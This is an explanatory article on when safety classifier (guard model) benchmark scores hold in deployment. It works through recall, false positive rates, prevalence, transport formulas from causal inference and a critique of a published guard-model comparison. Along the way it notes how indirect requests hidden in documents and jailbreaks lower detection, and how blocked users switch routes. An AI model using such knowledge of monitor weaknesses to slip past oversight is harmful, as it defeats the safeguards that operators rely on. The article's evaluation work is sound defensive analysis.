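# When safety classifier benchmark results hold in real deployments

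## What does a published safety classifier score measure?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels whether a prompt, a response or a record of an AI agent's actions violates a written safety policy. Companies that run chatbots and agents use classifiers alongside the main model because training that model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Developers usually publish accuracy figures with a classifier, and other companies use those figures to choose one to run on their own users' messages. Whether the figures hold for those messages depends on what they measured.

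A classifier on the way in reads the user's prompt before the main model answers. On the way out it reads the response, either whole or token by token as the model writes it. With agents, which run commands and call other software, it reads a log of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results that came back. The position alone can move the score a lot. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems, both dedicated classifiers and general-purpose models that they prompted to act as classifiers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 64.6% of their harmful prompts and 92.1% of their harmful responses. (The response set leaves out hate speech, but dropping hate speech from the prompts too would only raise the first figure to about 65%.)

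### Kinds of classifier

Some classifiers learn a fixed list of harms in training. One is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025. It checks prompts and responses and returns a harm category and a risk level of safe, unsafe or "controversial", according to its release post (Qwen, 2025). Google's ShieldGemma has a shorter list: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026).

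A policy-conditioned classifier reads the policy in its prompt, so an operator can change the rule without retraining the model. Mistral AI's Shieldstral is a recent example. *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) describes a request with three parts: an instruction that gives the context and strictness, a single yes/no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content to judge. The model combines its output scores for "yes" and "no" into one number between 0 and 1. Mistral AI says it chose this design because safety definitions differ between applications, so no single set of categories is correct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes the policy in its prompt, but it writes out its reasoning first, at a low, medium or high effort that the operator picks. The distinction between policy-conditioned and fixed-category classifiers is not always clear. In a table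 of guard models, *TRACE* (2026) marks Nvidia's NemotronGuard and the YuFeng-XGuard models as accepting user-defined risk categories, and every version of Meta's Llama Guard as not accepting them.

A probe is a small classifier that takes another model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitored model has already computed its activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The paper's findings informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. A newer probe, Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, is built to detect cyber misuse in agent logs. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters and works on the activations of one model, Beam-501B-A23B. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection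 of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation within a log. A text monitor built on the model Kimi K3 detects 72.7%. Both monitors were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation logs.

### The metrics

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and gets these counts:

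| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating inputs that the classifier flags, here 900/1,000 = 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 30/1,000 = 3%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly violating, 900/930 = 96.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.968 × 0.9 / (0.968 + 0.9), or about 0.933.

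Recall and the false positive rate each come from a single row of the table. Precision and F1 use both rows, so they also depend on prevalence, the share of inputs that are truly violating. This developer set prevalence at one half.

Recall is of little use without the false positive rate, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Among the systems that Waibl and colleagues tested on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts that the researchers had put into the same style. *Omni-UBench* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small multimodal model that scored 80.3 on safety but only 11.7 on the test for over-sensitivity.

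Many classifiers produce a continuous score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an input counts as flagged. Raising the threshold lowers recall and the false positive rate together, so the pair "90% and 3%" belongs to one threshold. AUC is a way to grade the scores without choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violating input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The table above is not enough to compute it, because the individual scores are missing. If someone feeds in bare yes/no verdicts anyway, most pairs are ties and the formula collapses to

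AUC = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2,

which gives 0.935 here. That number has lost the thing that makes AUC useful, because it describes only the threshold that produced the verdicts.

### What a score averages over

Recall is the share of violating inputs that a classifier catches, so it can change with the mix of inputs even if the classifier's verdict on each input stays the same. OpenAI's model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, published in November 2026, gives recall by group. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that recall was about 61.3% for violating images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Any overall figure therefore depends on how many images of each group the test contained. Kramár and colleagues define nine separate error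 rates for different types of input, including one for long prompts from ordinary traffic and one for attacks spread over several turns.

The average also depends on the rule for deciding which inputs count as violations. For the Iris Cyber Probe, another language model acts as the judge and labels each chunk by working through a fixed graph of policy questions. A chunk gets a label only if every path the judge could reasonably take ends in the same answer, and Alfano and colleagues score the probe only on labelled chunks. The 93.1% therefore excludes the cases the judge found ambiguous, which are probably the hard ones. Waibl and colleagues likewise kept borderline content out of their moderation prompts. Both choices make the labels cleaner, but they probably also make the scores higher than they would be on live traffic, which includes borderline messages.

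A score also depends on the configuration, which is everything the operator sets: the prompt template, the policy text, the number of policies, the threshold, the output format, the reasoning effort and what text the classifier sees. Changing the prompt alone can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a one-line instruction with a longer policy-style prompt on the same 1,400 inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%.

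OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard gives widely different scores for the same classifier, each of which measures performance on a particular test rather than overall accuracy. The 20-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 82.9% on a 2022 moderation dataset, with OpenAI's internal policies in the prompt, and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of user queries to a chatbot, with a short hand-written prompt. On an internal test with several policies in the prompt at once, it scores 43.6% on exact-match accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the verdicts on all the supplied policies are correct.

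### Inside a comparison of 14 open guard models

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 items and ranked them by recall. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 84.0%, while Llama Guard 4 scored 33.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 24.9%. The researchers conclude that many widely deployed models are dangerously conservative. A deployer who looked only at this ranking would pick Qwen3Guard.

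The items come from four public datasets. RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of web text, supplies 85% of them, including every item labeled "safe" and 73% of the unsafe ones. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain requests that a chatbot should refuse, together supply 257 items. The headline recall is therefore mostly recall on toxic web text, and the breakdown by source looks quite different. The last column of this table gives the same three classifiers' recall on the harmful prompts in *BELLS-O*, which are divided equally among 11 harm categories.

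| Classifier | Web text | HarmBench | All items in the comparison | Waibl and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20.2% | 80.6% | 24.9% | 89.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 22.0% | 92.2% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 37.9% | 81.6% | 45.5% | 18.3% |

The two studies rank these classifiers in exactly opposite order. The mix of inputs explains much of the gap for gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard, since both do far better on direct harmful requests than on web text. ShieldGemma's results are harder to explain. It caught 82% of HarmBench in one study but only 18% of broadly similar requests in the other, where it also flagged only 3% of the hate speech, even though hate speech is one of the few categories it is designed to detect. A difference in configuration seems the most likely cause, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

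The labels on the web text come from Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, with scores above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues also tried other cut-offs without changing the classifiers' verdicts. At a cut-off of 0.3, Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 0.819, the highest of the 14 classifiers. At 0.7, its F1 is 0.494 and nine classifiers score higher. Some of that drop occurs because the share of items labelled unsafe falls from 90.6% to 24.4%. The researchers call their rankings stable across cut-offs, which is true of Qwen3Guard's first place on recall but not of its rank on F1.

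Qwen3Guard's first place on recall depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count the "controversial" label as unsafe. They report that counting it as safe would cut the model's recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and drop it to tenth. Precision would rise from 68.8% to 89.1%. An operator who counts "controversial" as safe is therefore effectively running a different classifier with the same weights.

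The paper doesn't report a false positive rate, but one can be calculated from its other figures. Qwen3Guard caught 84.0% of 43,393 unsafe items, or about 36,400. At a precision of 68.8%, that implies about 53,000 flags in total, of which some 16,500 were on safe items. Since there were 35,938 safe items, the false positive rate is about 46%. Borderline labels don't fully explain this, because the rate is still about a quarter with the cut-off at 0.3, which leaves only the mildest text in the safe group. The same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard, which is near the bottom of the ranking. The paper's chart of error counts implies about 21% for the same model, so the chart and the tables can't both be right, although the tables agree with one another. The column headed "ROC-AUC" doesn't help, because its values almost exactly match the yes/no shortcut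 above.

Harsh and colleagues leave other details missing or unclear that matter to anyone reusing the scores. They gave gpt-oss-safeguard a separate policy prompt for each harm category but do not print the policies, which are a large part of what they tested because the model classifies text according to the policy it is given. They dropped outputs that contained errors but do not say how many. They list DynaGuard at 8 billion parameters in one place and name its 4-billion-parameter version in another. The toxicity label averages the scores of a text's opening and its continuation, but the evaluation covers "only prompts", so it is unclear whether the classifiers saw all the text the label is based on.

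### From the test to a support assistant

Go back to the classifier with 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate, and say that it is a policy-conditioned one which the developer tested with one policy in the prompt. A company wants to use it on a customer-support assistant that receives a million messages a day and enforces eight policies. The developer's test is the source setting and the assistant is the target setting. To transport a result is to carry it from source to target, either unchanged or corrected by a formula, and researchers in causal inference mark the differences that could get in the way on a selection diagram. Here the differences are these:

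- **Prevalence.** Half of the test prompts were harmful. Among a million support messages the share is probably tiny.
- **Source of the inputs.** The assistant's messages come from customers with orders and complaints, and some kinds of message may have no counterpart in the test.
- **Number of policies.** The company enforces eight, and may put them all in one prompt to save money.
- **Wording.** The company writes its policies in its own words, and customers can phrase the same request in many ways.
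- **Labelling rule.** The company's reviewers may draw the line in a different place from the people or models that labelled the test.
- **Pipeline.** The classifier may have to read whole conversations, retrieved documents or the assistant's replies, where in the test it read single prompts.

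## What would justify carrying a score from one setting to another?

The company still has to work out which of the listed differences between the developer's test and the support assistant matter, and what to do about them. Researchers in education and psychology have long had the same problem with experiments, and they call it the problem of external validity. For example, a head teacher may want to know whether to adopt a teaching method that worked in another school.

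### Threats to external validity

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) distinguishes internal validity from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and external validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to.

They describe threats to external validity as interactions, in which the effect depends on something else present in the experiment. For example, an anti-prejudice film might only influence people who have just answered a hundred questions about anti-Semitism, because the questions alerted them to the theme. Researchers who gave everyone the questionnaire could correctly measure the film's effect on those people and still not know whether it would influence an ordinary cinema audience.

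Campbell and Stanley don't think logic can settle whether a result carries over to another setting. Strictly speaking, a result holds only for the conditions of the experiment, including the barometric pressure. Researchers generalize beyond those conditions by guessing which ones matter. Research on teaching can safely ignore the magnetic field but not an earlier test, which may have changed the pupils. Research on iron bars can ignore an earlier weighing but not the magnetic field, which might affect the bars. Campbell and Stanley advise making experiments as similar to the conditions of application as internal validity allows.

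Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define external validity as whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. This includes generalising to a setting no broader than the original, such as applying a result about children in Memphis to children in Dallas, which is closer to what a company does when it relies on a classifier's benchmark score for its own deployment. One of their examples shows how much a result can depend on details that nobody wrote down. A Boston team reported that the drug Endostatin shrank tumours, but other researchers couldn't reproduce the effect, even with drugs shipped from the Boston lab, until they travelled there to learn how to make, store, handle and inject it. A classifier's prompt template and output format are details of this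 kind.

According to Shadish and colleagues, the best basis for generalising is a random sample from the target population, but experimenters can seldom get one. Without it, scientists judge how similar the study looks to the target, set aside differences they know to be irrelevant, look for differences that limit the result, extrapolate, and try to explain why the effect occurs. Shadish and colleagues admit that most experimental work probably relies on surface similarity, which they consider the weakest of these. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this approach to trials that give some people access to an AI system, and advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

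Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that the literature on the subject consists mainly of threats and rarely states "licensing assumptions", conditions that, if true, would justify carrying a result over. They think this is partly because a researcher who lists threats looks prudent, while one who states an assumption seems to endorse it and invites critics to imagine cases where it fails. So researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The other reason is technical. Anyone can describe a threat in plain English, but stating a precise assumption about two environments requires a formal language for how they differ.

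The complaint is a little unfair to Shadish and colleagues, since random sampling is a licensing condition and they recommend it wherever it is feasible. But the complaint does apply in the usual case, where nobody sampled from the target. It also applies to a model card that warns that performance may differ in deployment, because a deployer can't do much with a description of a threat. An example of a licensing assumption is that recall on each type of attack is the same in every product, which someone can test, though it may well be false.

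### Selection diagrams

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A helps to determine B. A selection diagram starts from the causal diagram that two settings have in common. For each variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings, the analyst adds a node marked S that points at it. The difference may lie in how the variable depends on its causes, or in the background factors that affect it from outside the diagram. Where no S points at a variable, the analyst assumes that its mechanism is the same in both settings. These assumptions would justify carrying a score from one setting to the other. If an S points at every variable, the analyst has no reason to think that the settings share any mechanism, and has to start again in the target setting.

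The formal definition of transportability involves three bodies of data:

- P, what someone can observe in the source without intervening
- I, the results of experiments in the source
- P′, what someone can observe in the target, where experiments are not possible

A causal relation is transportable if its value in the target setting can be uniquely computed from P, I and P′ in every model that fits the selection diagram. Two special cases do not require combining data from the two settings. In direct transportability, the relation has the same value in both settings, so the source result can be used unchanged. A relation is trivially transportable if it can be computed from the target's own data alone.

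*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives the briefest account of the standard examples, in which someone wants to apply the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York. In each example, the cities differ in some third variable, Z. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y when the experimenters set the treatment to x, and a prime marks quantities for New York. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

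Suppose first that Z is age. The treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. Los Angeles is 70% younger people, so the overall cure rate in the trial is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. New York is only 40% younger people. If S points at age and nothing else, the cure rate within each age group is the same in both cities, and the transport formula is

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)

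which gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%.

Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and that Z is language skill. Skill has no effect on the treatment or the cure, but it goes with age. To keep the numbers simple, let the low-skill patients in Los Angeles be exactly the younger ones. The figures then look identical to the previous ones: the treatment cures 60% of low-skill patients and 40% of high-skill patients, and the low-skill group makes up 70% of Los Angeles and 40% of New York. But suppose New Yorkers are the same ages as people in Los Angeles and simply acquire the skill earlier. Then S points at skill and not at age, and the formula is

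P′(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

so the answer is still 54%. Reweighting by skill would give 48%, which is wrong, because many of the high-skill New Yorkers are young and respond to treatment as young people do. (If New York really is older, 54% is wrong as well, and the correct weights are age shares that nobody measured.)

In the last example Z is a biological marker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the cure. Say the marker drops in 80% of treated patients in Los Angeles. The cure rate is 60% when it drops and 30% when it doesn't, which makes 54% overall. In New York the marker drops in only half of the people who take the treatment. If the cities differ only in how the marker responds to treatment, the formula is

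P′(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z | x)

and the answer is 45%. The weights are now the marker's frequencies among people who take the treatment, where the age formula used frequencies in the whole population. Observational data from New York can supply these weights only if nothing unmeasured affects both who takes the treatment and how their marker behaves. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, lists the three formulas together, but the biomarker formula there has no do-operator in its first term. Both later papers include it, and it matters whenever something unmeasured affects both treatment and outcome.

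The age and skill examples have the same trial results and the same difference between the cities, but the right answer is 48% in the age example and 54% in the skill example. More data on the recorded variables wouldn't settle which answer applies, because that depends on how the difference between the cities came about. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal rather than a statistical notion.

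The general condition for using the age formula is called S-admissibility. A set of variables is S-admissible if, once you know those variables and the treatment, knowing a patient's city doesn't help predict the outcome. Reweighting by such a set is valid if researchers have measured it and the treatment doesn't affect it.

For some diagrams, no formula exists. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this for a diagram in which the treatment and outcome share an unmeasured cause and S points at the outcome. They construct two models that agree on everything observable in both cities and on every experiment in the source city, so the available data cannot distinguish between them. In the target city, however, the treatment always produces the outcome under one model and does so half the time under the other.

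### A selection diagram for a safety classifier

The diagram for a classifier can be quite small. It has six variables:

- H, whether an input violates the policy under the developer's labelling rule
- Z, the input type, such as a direct request or text inside a retrieved document
- M, the message itself
- C, the configuration
- F, the verdict, which is 1 if the classifier flags the input
- L, the label that reviewers in a given setting would assign

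An arrow runs from H to Z because harmful inputs come in a different mix of types from harmless ones. Other arrows run from H and Z to M, from M and C to F, and from M to L. In the developer's test, L equals H by definition. The arrow between H and M starts at H because developers often build test sets by deciding to write a harmful prompt of a certain type and then writing it. One could reasonably draw it from M to H instead, since the message determines whether an input is a violation.

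The support assistant may differ from the test in four places:

| S points at | In the support assistant | What happens to the developer's recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H (prevalence) | Very few messages are harmful | It carries over unchanged |
| Z (input type) | Harmful inputs arrive by other routes | A formula can correct it |
| L (labelling rule) | Reviewers draw the line elsewhere | Someone has to relabel the test items or run a new test |
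| C (configuration) | Eight policies in one prompt, with new wording | It requires a new test |

No arrow runs from an S to F, which means we assume the company runs the same model weights that were tested. No arrow runs from an S to M either, which means we also make the much stronger assumption that harmful messages of a given type in the support assistant are like those in the test.

### The transport formula for recall

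Recall in the target is the probability of a flag given a harmful input, P′(F = 1 | H = 1). Splitting harmful inputs by type gives

P′(F = 1 | H = 1) = Σ_z P′(F = 1 | H = 1, z) × P′(z | H = 1)

which is true in any setting. The next step replaces the target's recall within each type by the source's:

P′(F = 1 | H = 1) = Σ_z P(F = 1 | H = 1, z) × P′(z | H = 1)

This is valid when S points only at H and Z, because those differences can then affect the verdict only through prevalence or input type. Target recall is the average of source recall across input types, weighted by each type's share of harmful inputs in the target. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, which also works for the false positive rate if harmless inputs replace harmful ones.

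The formula rests on four assumptions. Recall within each input type has to be stable between the settings. The developer has to have tested every input type that occurs in the target setting (overlap). Both settings also have to use the same labelling rule and the same configuration.

Take the developer's classifier with 90% recall. Suppose that 80% of the harmful test prompts were direct requests, of which it caught 95%. The other 20% were indirect, with the harmful request inside a document or web page, and it caught 70% of those. That is where the 90% comes from: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%. In the support assistant, suppose 30% of harmful inputs are direct and 70% are indirect. Then

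recall = 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 28.5% + 49% = 77.5%.

The classifier is no worse at either type, but it now misses 225 of every 1,000 harmful inputs, up from 100 in the test.

Like the biomarker formula, this one uses a conditional distribution, so the weights have to be shares of harmful inputs. It is easy to use shares of all messages by mistake. If 95% of all the company's messages are direct, this mistake gives 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%, which is higher than the developer's own figure. Finding each type's share of harmful inputs means labelling some live traffic, which is harder than counting messages.

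The company needs recall by type to predict recall in the support assistant. The published 90% and the 80/20 split are consistent with a classifier that catches every direct request and half of the indirect ones, which would have 65% recall in the assistant. They are also consistent with one that catches 87.5% of direct requests and every indirect one, which would have 96.25%. Averaging several benchmarks doesn't help either. A plain average of 95% and 70% is 82.5%, which is wrong for both the test and the assistant. Pearl describes ordinary meta-analysis as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas", and an average over benchmarks has the same defect, because its weights reflect how many benchmarks of each kind someone happened to include.

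Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain when it gives a lot of weight to a type of prompt that the developer tested with few examples. If the test had 1,000 harmful prompts, only 200 of them were indirect. The 95% margin of error is then about 1.8 percentage points for the original 90% and about 4.5 points for the reweighted 77.5%, even if the company knows its own mix exactly.

### What reweighting cannot supply

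Stable recall within types is the assumption most likely to fail without anyone noticing. If "direct harmful request" were a type with stable recall, each classifier would have similar recall on HarmBench and on Waibl and colleagues' harmful prompts. The two figures, compared earlier, differ by about 8 percentage points for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 22 for Llama Guard 4 and 63 for ShieldGemma, so two sets of inputs can fit the same description and produce very different scores. This is a rough check that doesn't show which assumption failed, because the prompts were different and the configurations may have been too.

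A type can also be a poor proxy, as language skill was for age. Say a developer reports recall for short and long messages, and recall is lower on the long ones because many of them hide a request inside a document. In the support assistant, harmful messages are long because angry customers paste in their complaint history and put a plain threat at the end. Reweighting by length would lower the recall estimate even though these threats aren't hidden. Narrower types make stable recall more plausible, but they leave fewer test items in each type and make it more likely that some types have none.

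Overlap fails when a type of input has no test items. Suppose the support assistant accepts screenshots, which the developer never tested, and harmful inputs are 30% direct requests, 60% indirect text and 10% screenshots. The tested types contribute 0.3 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 70.5% to overall recall. Overall recall is therefore between 70.5%, if the classifier misses every harmful screenshot, and 80.5%, if it catches them all. That range may be narrow enough for a decision. If screenshots were half of the harmful inputs, the range would be 50 points wide and the company would have to test the classifier on screenshots.

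A new configuration is worse, because the company then doesn't know the recall for any type. The developer measured recall under one prompt and one policy, and reweighting those results can't show what recall would be under a different prompt or policy. The company can't safely assume even the direction of the change, since Waibl and colleagues' longer prompt helped one model and hurt another. The threshold is a partial exception, because if the developer publishes the classifier's score for every test item, anyone can recount the flags at a different threshold without running the model again.

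A company can sometimes correct for a difference in labelling rules without rerunning the classifier. If it can see the test items and the verdicts, it could relabel the items under its own rule and recompute recall. But with a policy-conditioned classifier, the company will probably put its own rule into the prompt too, which changes the configuration and therefore the verdicts.

### Causal and statistical transport

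Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems are about causal effects, such as the effect of giving everyone in New York a treatment. Recall is a simpler quantity because its definition involves no intervention. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their method can also carry statistical findings from one observational study to another. Researchers can then avoid remeasuring some variables in the target, and pooling the data gives more precise estimates of whatever the two settings share.

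The recall formula is this kind of statistical transport. The justification for it is still causal, because an analyst places the S-nodes by thinking about what produces the messages, labels and verdicts.

Some of a deployer's questions are fully causal, such as how much harmful content the classifier will stop once it is running. People whose requests it blocks may try again in another way, so the mix of input types after launch depends partly on the classifier. Input type then corresponds to the biomarker, and weights taken from logs before launch are wrong. If half of the people who make direct harmful requests switched to indirect ones, the mix of direct and indirect requests would go from 30/70 to 15/85, and recall would fall from 77.5% to 73.75%. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar effect in medicine. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies rush to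 sell products that lower it, and the distribution of cholesterol in the population changes.

A company can estimate its classifier's recall at the time of sampling by drawing a random sample of its own live traffic and labeling it correctly. This is ordinary statistical inference from a sample to the population it came from, so it doesn't require a selection diagram, which is for carrying over results from another setting.

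### Separate findings may not form a chain

A company rarely wants to know recall for its own sake. It may want to know how many harmful inputs will get past both the classifier and the human reviewers who check its flags, and the answer usually draws on more than one study. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step does not automatically amount to good evidence for the whole. In symbols:

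Warr(C1) ∧ Warr(C2) ⇏ Warr(C2 ∘ C1)

Warr(C) means there is enough evidence for inference C given its declared use, and C2 ∘ C1 means making inference C1, then C2.

Reynolds proposes a "projectibility audit", a written record of what each step extends, from where to where, and on what evidence. The audit describes each end of a step in five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two steps can be joined only if the end of one matches the start of the next in all five fields, or if separate evidence covers the difference. Even then, the steps' assumptions must be compatible, and the analyst must carry forward their uncertainty and any data they share.

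In one of Reynolds's examples, a law firm combines two correct findings. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. Neither figure covers a search that misses a controlling precedent. If that happens on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include a new search, a fifth of the final memos are defective. In a similar real case, Magesh and colleagues measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two legal-research products that vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations because of their design.

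Steps can also match in every field and still fail to combine. Suppose benchmark scores predict how many defects a system's drafts contain, and reviewers catch 90% of defects across all systems. The high-scoring systems might fail mainly by leaving out precedents, which reviewers tend to miss, and the weaker ones by inventing citations, which reviewers tend to spot. Reviewers would then catch fewer than 90% of the defects in drafts from the best systems. Predicting how many defects remain after review therefore requires the catch rate at each benchmark score, but the review study gives only the rate across all systems.

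Input type can cause the same problem in the support assistant. Suppose reviewers uphold 98% of correct flags on direct requests but only 60% on indirect ones, where they have to find the problem in a long document. With the developer's mix of inputs, they would uphold 92% of correct flags overall. Multiplying 90% recall by 92% gives an estimate that the company stops 83% of harmful inputs. Someone who corrects recall to 77.5% but keeps the 92% gets 71%. To get the right answer, the analyst has to calculate the result for each input type separately and then add them, which gives 0.3 × 95% × 98% + 0.7 × 70% × 60%, or about 57%.

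Reynolds distinguishes this kind of chain from replacement, where someone measures the outcome directly in the target setting. If the company tests the whole system on its own traffic, it no longer needs the developer's score for that decision. But this test doesn't show that the developer's benchmark predicts performance elsewhere, because that would require results for several classifiers in both settings.

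The measurement theorist Michael Kane argued in 2013 that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, anyone using a score must set out the inferences that lead from it to the decision, and more ambitious claims require stronger support. A complete argument of this kind would already include the assumptions that join the steps, and Reynolds concedes that the principle fills no gap in Kane's theory. Where the claim is causal, Reynolds defers to Pearl and Bareinboim's conditions. The argument for the audit is practical. Kane warns that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, but this assumes that the links have been joined, and in AI evaluation different organisations often produce them separately.

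That seems right for safety classifiers. The developer doesn't know that the company's reviewers struggle with long documents. The company can learn the classifier's recall on indirect requests only if the developer publishes it or the company tests it.

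## What happens when harmful inputs are much rarer than in the benchmark?

Half of the prompts in the developer's test were harmful. Suppose only one in a thousand messages to the support assistant is harmful. If nothing else differs between the two settings, recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate stays at 3%, but almost all flags are wrong.

### Precision at low prevalence

Write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Then πR is the share of all inputs that are harmful and flagged, and (1 − π)F is the share that are harmless and flagged. Bayes' rule gives precision as

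precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the developer's test, the share of flagged messages that are harmful is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.015), or 96.8%. In the support assistant, it is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.02997), or 2.9%. Of a million messages a day, 1,000 are harmful and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 3% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 29,970 false alarms. A reviewer would find about one real violation in every 34 flags.

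| Prevalence | Correct flags per million | False alarms per million | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 450,000 | 15,000 | 96.8% | 0.933 | 93.5% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 27,000 | 76.9% | 0.829 | 96.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 29,700 | 23.3% | 0.370 | 96.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 29,970 | 2.9% | 0.056 | 97.0% |

F1 falls sharply along with precision. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, rises toward 97%, the share of harmless messages that the classifier leaves unflagged. Accuracy is useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

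The false positive rate, recall and AUC stay the same, because none of them depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs.

A flag multiplies the odds that an input is harmful by R/F, the recall divided by the false positive rate. R/F is 30 here, so odds of 1 to 1 become 30 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 30 to 999. For half of the support assistant's flags to be correct, R/F would have to be 999, so a classifier with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of 0.09%. A test with 1,000 harmless prompts is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate would be about 0.3%.

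Changing prevalence can also change which classifier looks best. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) converts seven safety datasets into a single flag/do-not-flag task, with about 200 items from each. It includes roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items so that a model can't do well by flagging everything. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B had the highest accuracy of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 82.7% compared with OLMo's 67.8%. If only 0.1% of inputs were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, Gemma's accuracy would be about 73% and OLMo's about 90%.

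Hu also compares the models by weighted error, (1 − π) × false positive rate + πλ × miss rate, where π is the prevalence of harmful content and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the models when harmful content is rare. But never flagging anything has a weighted error of only πλ, and Hu's figures imply that this is lower than OLMo's at every combination of π and λ where OLMo beats the other models. At 1% prevalence with λ = 1, for example, OLMo's weighted error is 0.102, compared with 0.01 for never flagging anything. None of these models would be worth running in that setting without a different threshold.

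### When recall and the false positive rate change too

So far only prevalence has changed, but a support desk's harmful and harmless messages probably also differ in kind from a benchmark's. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

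In medicine, recall is called sensitivity, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating both as stable for practical purposes, though it acknowledges that they can vary with prevalence. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are a matter of degree. If diabetes is defined as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L, for instance, a small measurement error can misclassify someone at 7.1 but not someone at 12. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the people with the disease are close to the cutoff.

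In one of their simulations, the whole population becomes healthier while the cutoff that defines the disease stays the same. Fewer people have the disease, and a larger share of those who do are only just over the cutoff, so sensitivity falls. Specificity rises because more of the healthy people are far below it. The effect also appears in real data. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

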